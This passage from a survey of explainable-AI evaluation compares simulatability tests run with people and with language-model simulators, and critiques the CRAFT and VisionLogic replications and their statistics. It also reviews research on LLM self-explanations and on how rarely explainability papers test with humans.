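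The similarity score is also ambiguous, because a high score can mean either that the classes really look alike or that the heatmap marked places where they happen not to differ. On leaves, the score ranges from 0.277 to 0.440 across methods, although every method was explaining the same classifier and the same two plant families.

The "where, not what" hypothesis remains plausible without a threshold, but three scenarios cannot establish it. The fox scenario also differed from the husky and leaf scenarios in other ways, including the classifier and the pictures. CRAFT, a later method designed to show the "what", did not help in the fox scenario either.

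### Language models as participants

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), also from DEEL, kept the prediction task but replaced the human meta-predictor with a large language model, called an LLM simulator. Because these simulators read text, the study used text classifiers, which sorted film reviews by sentiment, short biographies by occupation and tweets by emotion.

The explanations were concept-based, meaning that they showed which recurring patterns a classifier uses. A concept here is a direction in the classifier's internal representation of a text, and the simulator sees it mainly as a short list of the words that activate it most. The test has three phases:

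- In the initial phase, the simulator receives a description of the task and, in some conditions, the concepts that matter most for each class.
- In the learning phase, it sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and, in some conditions, the concepts behind each prediction.
- In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's output on 20 new texts without explanations.

Some conditions skip the learning phase. As in the test with people, the classifier is wrong on half of the selected texts.

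Testing explanations with a language model is much cheaper than recruiting participants. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7, while a single group of human participants cost about $50. They ranked the methods by comparing them in pairs under identical settings and counting each method's wins. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which describes each text as a sum of concepts with no negative amounts, came first. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which describe each text with only a few active concepts, tied for second with independent component analysis. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition (SVD), two older techniques that compress the information into as few directions as possible, ranked below giving no explanation at all. NMF also came first with two Gemini models, and the rankings were broadly similar.

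The simulators' scores correlated positively with measures of faithfulness and negatively with measures of complexity. Colin and colleagues had found no positive relation between people's scores and faithfulness. The two studies used different explanations, data and metrics as well as different participants, so the contrast does not show that language models use explanations differently from people. But it does mean we can't assume the two tests measure the same thing.

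Poché and colleagues concede that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce the same ranking. They rely on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), in which seven language models repeated an earlier experiment with human participants. The participants had read short explanations of an app's verdicts on whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or a chemical was safe. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the agreement varied with the model and with whether it could see its earlier answers. This result is encouraging for short verbal explanations but provides little evidence about lists of words drawn from a network's internal directions.

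### What the re-examination found

*ConSim* had already reported a possible problem with using language models as simulators. Explanations made no clear difference when the simulators saw the real class names, and Poché and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. When they also ran the test with names such as "surgeon" replaced by labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped.

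Poché, Jourdan and colleagues examined both versions of the test in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026). They used new simulators and more datasets, and added heatmap-style word scores and written rationales to the explanations. The broad ranking held up, with SAEs now first, but the results cast doubt on what the ranking means.

With real class names, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when they had only the task description and the names, with no examples or explanations. Always giving the true label would score only 0.5, so a score of 0.7 requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without having seen any of its answers. Balancing the test items, which Colin and colleagues used to neutralise prior knowledge in people, does not neutralise it here. (They ran no group without examples, so nobody knows how people would do under the same condition.)

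The simulators most clearly judged the text themselves, rather than predicting the classifier's answers, on IMDB film reviews. Given only the task description and class names, they matched the true label more than 90% of the time, but their agreement with the classifier stayed between 45% and 53% whatever information they received. Explicitly telling a simulator to imitate another classifier generally lowered its score.

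Concept explanations still raised the scores of three of the four simulators, typically by one to three points and by more on emotions that are easy to confuse. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations. The content of the concepts sometimes made no difference. For a classifier of dentists, physicians and surgeons, an SAE and SVD both scored 0.712, although the SAE described "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while SVD offered "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it.

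Hiding the class names created a different problem, because an explanation could then score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues added a baseline whose only "concept" for each class is the class's own name. From it, the simulator can learn that Class_0 means "surgeon", but nothing about how the classifier decides. With names hidden, this baseline beat every real concept method, SAEs by 2 points and the others by more. Part of the real methods' gain probably comes from the same leak, since a concept made up of "dentistry" and "teeth" also reveals the class. Replacing the class name inside the explanations would not help, because synonyms would still reveal it.

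These results come from simulators of at most 15 billion parameters that did not reason before answering. A stronger model might imitate the classifier more closely, as instructed, or it might just be better at finding the true label. Researchers still use automated scores to approximate how useful explanations are to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) does this with an automated agent and describes the link between such scores and human evaluations as established.

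The recommendations in the re-examination, together with the evidence behind them, give a reader several things to check in a study that uses LLM simulators:

- Look for the simulator's score without examples or explanations. If that score is close to the one with explanations, the simulator is probably solving the task itself.
- If the study hides the class names, look for a baseline that only reveals them. A method that cannot beat it may be doing nothing more than giving away the labels.
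- See whether the test texts include extra classifier errors. Poché and colleagues recommend over-sampling errors, because they show how the classifier differs from an ordinary reader.
- Compare the results of several simulators, reported separately, and give more weight to the more capable ones.
- Check the size of the gain as well as its statistical significance, and whether the study repeated the test with enough different samples of texts.
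- Ask whether the simulator could already do the task from its training. New or difficult tasks leave more room for an explanation to matter.

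## Repeating the test on newer explanations, and the debate over usefulness

If heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show where a classifier looks but not what it detects there, an explanation that shows both should do better. DEEL researchers built such a method and tested it in the same three scenarios. Their paper, *CRAFT*, appeared in 2023 at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and its eight authors include all four from the 2022 study.

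### How CRAFT finds concepts

CRAFT explains one class at a time, in four steps:

1. It gathers images that the classifier assigned to the class, rightly or wrongly, and cuts crops from them.
2. It feeds the crops through the network up to a chosen layer and stores each crop's activations, the numbers that the layer produces, as one row of a table A. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates A by the product UWᵀ. Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop.
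3. It ranks the concepts by their effect on the output. To do so, it multiplies the amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network and records how much the class score varies. A concept's importance is the share of that variation that would remain, on average, with all the other concepts held fixed.
4. It works out how the amount of each concept depends on the pixels, so that a method such as Grad-CAM can draw a separate heatmap for each concept.

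For each important concept, the user sees the image crops that contain the most of it and a heatmap of where it occurs in the picture. In one example, a network labels an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT traces the mistake to two concepts that the researchers call "dirt" and "ski pants" (typical of people shovelling snow). CRAFT doesn't name the concepts, so a person has to decide what the crops for each one have in common.

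To test whether people could recognize CRAFT's concepts, the researchers showed them five image crops from one class, four of them from the same concept, and asked for the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The 37 lay participants succeeded 61% of the time and the 36 machine learning specialists 70%. CRAFT can split a muddled concept by repeating the factorization at an earlier layer. This raised the success rates to 67% and 75%, though only the lay participants' improvement was statistically significant.

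### CRAFT's scores

The comparison included ACE, an older concept method that cuts images into segments, groups the segments that produce similar activations, and discards outliers. Because ACE does not show where its concepts occur in a given picture, the researchers also tested a version of CRAFT without heatmaps.

| Utility | Husky | Leaves | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
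| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On huskies, CRAFT users predicted 94% of the classifier's answers. Their Utility of 1.53 is close to 1.62, the maximum possible given the baseline. Participants who saw the concepts without heatmaps averaged 85%, so showing where a concept occurs seems to help even when people already know what it is.

The advantage on leaves is much less certain. CRAFT users averaged 86.1%, against 84.8% for people who had used Saliency maps in 2022. The new groups had only 22 to 32 people each, and the researchers compared them with the 2022 baseline group instead of recruiting a new one. Workers now needed 5,000 completed tasks to take part, down from 10,000. Differences between the two pools of workers could explain the 1.3-point lead over Saliency, but not the 33-point gain on huskies. The abstract describes the improvement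 as significant in two scenarios, but the account of the experiment gives no statistical test.

Adding the "what" did not help users on foxes, the scenario that had suggested it was missing. CRAFT users averaged 52%, eight points below the baseline, and ACE users averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

This result weakens the "where, not what" hypothesis without refuting it. CRAFT may have failed to convey the "what", since crops of a red fox's ear and a kit fox's ear could look much the same to a lay person. The classifier's errors may also follow no rule simple enough to learn from 15 pictures, in which case no explanation would pass this test. In his thesis, Fel considers the possibility that the classifier needs to reason more like a person before people can follow it. He trained models to imitate human explanations and found that they also became more accurate. Running the fox scenario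 on a classifier trained that way would test his idea directly.

### An outside team repeats the test

In *VisionLogic* (2025), Geng, Jiang and colleagues reused the protocol to compare their own concept method with ACE and CRAFT. The team, from three Canadian universities, shares no authors with the 2022 study.

VisionLogic ranks the features that feed a network's final layer by their contribution to the prediction, and keeps the fewest top-ranked ones that reproduce it. For each of these features, it then blurs parts of the picture until the feature falls below a threshold, and draws a box around the part whose blurring caused the drop.

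Geng and colleagues recruited 531 people on Prolific, a platform for research participants, and kept 465. Screening removed 12%, compared with 37% on Mechanical Turk in 2022. Participants earned $2 for a questionnaire designed to take 8 to 10 minutes.

| Utility | Husky | Otter/beaver | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
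| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| Baseline accuracy | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

CRAFT fell from 1.53 to 0.89 on huskies, from the best score in one study to the worst in the other. Its users' accuracy dropped from 94% to 61%. Too much changed between the studies to call this a failed replication:

- **Images.** Otters and beavers replaced the leaves, because the leaf dataset was no longer available. Unlike the two leaf families, these are animals that most people can name.
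- **Display.** All three methods marked regions with boxes. This made the comparison more even, but CRAFT normally shows example crops and a heatmap for each concept. A box shows where to look, so this format may have removed the part of CRAFT that conveys the "what".
- **Reference images.** During the test, participants could look back at all the training examples. In 2022 they could see only those from the current session.
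- **Instructions.** The opening screen told people that if they saw no explanation, they were in the control group. Knowing this might have changed how hard they tried.
- **Placebo.** The control used "bottom-up saliency maps", the 2022 term for maps made without the classifier. However, the paper cited for them introduced the gradient-based Saliency method, which does use the classifier. It is therefore unclear whether this control was a true placebo.

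The fox baseline differs most. People without explanations predicted 84% to 89% of the classifier's answers, compared with about 60% in 2022. Naming the animal in each image would score 50% in the original design, so a baseline of 84% after five examples suggests the new classifier was right on most of the test images. Geng and colleagues do not name the classifier or give its error rate. If naming the animal usually predicted the answer, the fox scenario no longer tested whether people could foresee the classifier's mistakes, and an explanation could lower scores by drawing people away from the obvious answer.

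With baselines this high, even perfect accuracy would have given a Utility of only 1.12 on otters and beavers and 1.17 on foxes.

### The statistical objection

Geng and colleagues criticise earlier work for not reporting checks of the assumptions behind analysis of variance, which are that scores within each group roughly follow a bell curve and that the groups have similar spreads. In their own study, scores often broke the first assumption because many people scored close to 100%, so they switched to the Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares ranks, followed by Dunn's test for pairs of groups.

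VisionLogic beat every other condition on huskies, including the baseline (p = 0.03). On otters and beavers it beat ACE and CRAFT but not the baseline (p = 0.16), so the study does not establish that any explanation helped there. The fox scenario showed no significant difference overall (p = 0.058).

The objection is a fair criticism of the reporting, but it probably does not overturn the main 2022 results. Analysis of variance still works when data in groups of about 30 depart moderately from a bell curve, and most of the 2022 averages were well below 100%. The results most at risk are those close to the significance threshold, such as Integrated Gradients on leaves (p = 0.03).

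The appendix also gives the spread of scores, which helps in planning a new study. On huskies, the standard deviation between participants ranged from 17 to 24 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 20, a study needs about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points in a single comparison. That is twice the size of the 2022 groups, and correcting for several comparisons would require even more people.

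In both papers, the authors' own method performed best in the first two scenarios. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers know how to get the best from their own method and choose the display that suits it. But a developer's first result for a new method is weaker evidence than a comparison by a team that has no method of its own in the test, and neither paper provides such a comparison.

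### When language models explain themselves

A language model can also explain its own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, by Hong and Roth (2026), tested whether these explanations help people predict the model's other answers. The 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be whether all birds fly, and the second whether some birds fly. In the second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

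Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain amounts to 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The change in accuracy also ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending on how the researchers had written the follow-up questions. Given this variation, the abstract's statement that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy is too strong. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the phase without explanations came first, so practice could account for some of the gain.

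The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people became much surer of their predictions while barely getting better at them. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to show how a persuasive detail can distract people from what determines the model's answer.

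In a second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the same researchers replaced the people with a language model, GPT-5-mini. It predicted how three smaller models would answer 1,204 follow-up questions about short passages. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of exact matches by 18 to 24 percentage points, while seeing an explanation written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4 points.

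As a placebo control, the researchers then asked the predictor to predict one model's answers using a different model's reasoning about the same passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so roughly three quarters of the gain came from information about the task rather than about Llama.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They also had a separate model predict answers to altered questions, and self-explanations helped for every model they evaluated. They conclude that the explanations reveal some information an outside observer could not supply. The two results are compatible, since Llama's reasoning still worked about six points better for Llama than for the others. But both studies used a language model as the predictor,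 and the one test with people found almost no gain.

These studies belong to the same line of work as the DEEL experiment, but they are not evidence of its influence. Both of Hong and Roth's papers cite Hase and Bansal, and Doshi-Velez and Kim, but neither cites Colin and colleagues. *CRAFT* and *VisionLogic*, by contrast, explicitly adopt the 2022 protocol.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

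In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a publication database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract suggesting a test with people. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had run one.

That percentage is almost certainly too low. The search looked for words such as "user" or "human" near words such as "evaluation", "experiment" or "interview", but not "study", so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" could count as having no human test. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found.

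*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher rate of user studies at three leading machine learning conferences. Of 617 papers from 2023 and 2024, 11% included user studies, while 77% proposed new methods. A language model classified the papers and agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 sampled answers, so these percentages are also approximate. The rate depends on which papers are counted, but in every count only a small minority include human tests.

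Running a test with people does not guarantee useful evidence. Some of the studies that Suh and colleagues read only asked participants whether they thought something was explainable, and 13 of the 128 did not report how many people took part. Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies lacked features such as a baseline comparison, placebo explanations or enough detail for others to reproduce the study. Even the CRAFT experiment, which followed the 2022 protocol, had no placebo made of irrelevant concepts.

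### Foundations or more methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that better tests alone will not be enough. They want researchers to define what an explanation is for, and for whom, before developing more explanation methods. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Of these, 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, yet 76% said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. The authors warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to reply, and that people sometimes like explanations they misunderstand.

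Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to the objection that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, with theory following later. They argue that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because predictions visibly improved, while explainability has none. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a personal account of why the group wrote the paper, Srinivas (2026) hopes for a shared challenge like the one ImageNet gave computer vision.

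Utility is not yet standardized enough to be the basis for a shared challenge. CRAFT scored 1.53 in one laboratory and 0.89 in another, and one of the three original datasets is no longer available. A shared challenge would need fixed pictures, fixed classifier outputs and an agreed way to display each method, all kept in a public archive. Even then, it would measure only how much explanations help one kind of user with one task. Moshkovitz and colleagues advise against a single universal benchmark for tests with people, because tasks and users differ so much.

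### Research that may not need a human test

Some researchers study a network's internals to learn how it works, with no plan to show the results to lay people. Moshkovitz and colleagues say their criticism is not aimed mainly at such work. Suh and colleagues accept that work aimed at scientific discovery may not need broad testing with people, because specialists can check the discovered principles directly, but they think such cases are a small minority. The share may be larger at machine learning conferences, where the 2026 survey classed 19% of explainability papers as mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations.

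The case for exempting this work is strong. If a researcher claims that a certain feature detects fox ears, the natural test is to alter the ears and measure the feature. An online worker's ability to predict the classifier after eight minutes has little relevance to that claim.

But tests on the network also need comparison conditions. On a sample of 100 pictures, using the network ResNet-50, VisionLogic found a region that switched off the feature when blurred in 116 of 129 cases (90%). Geng and colleagues then blurred randomly placed rectangles of about the same area, which switched off the feature in 105 of the 129 cases. Without that comparison, the 90% success rate would have looked like much stronger evidence that the method had found the right region.

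The exemption also covers only the claim about the network. Showing that a feature responds to fox ears does not show that knowing this helps an engineer anticipate errors. A researcher who also claims that it helps needs to test that claim with engineers.
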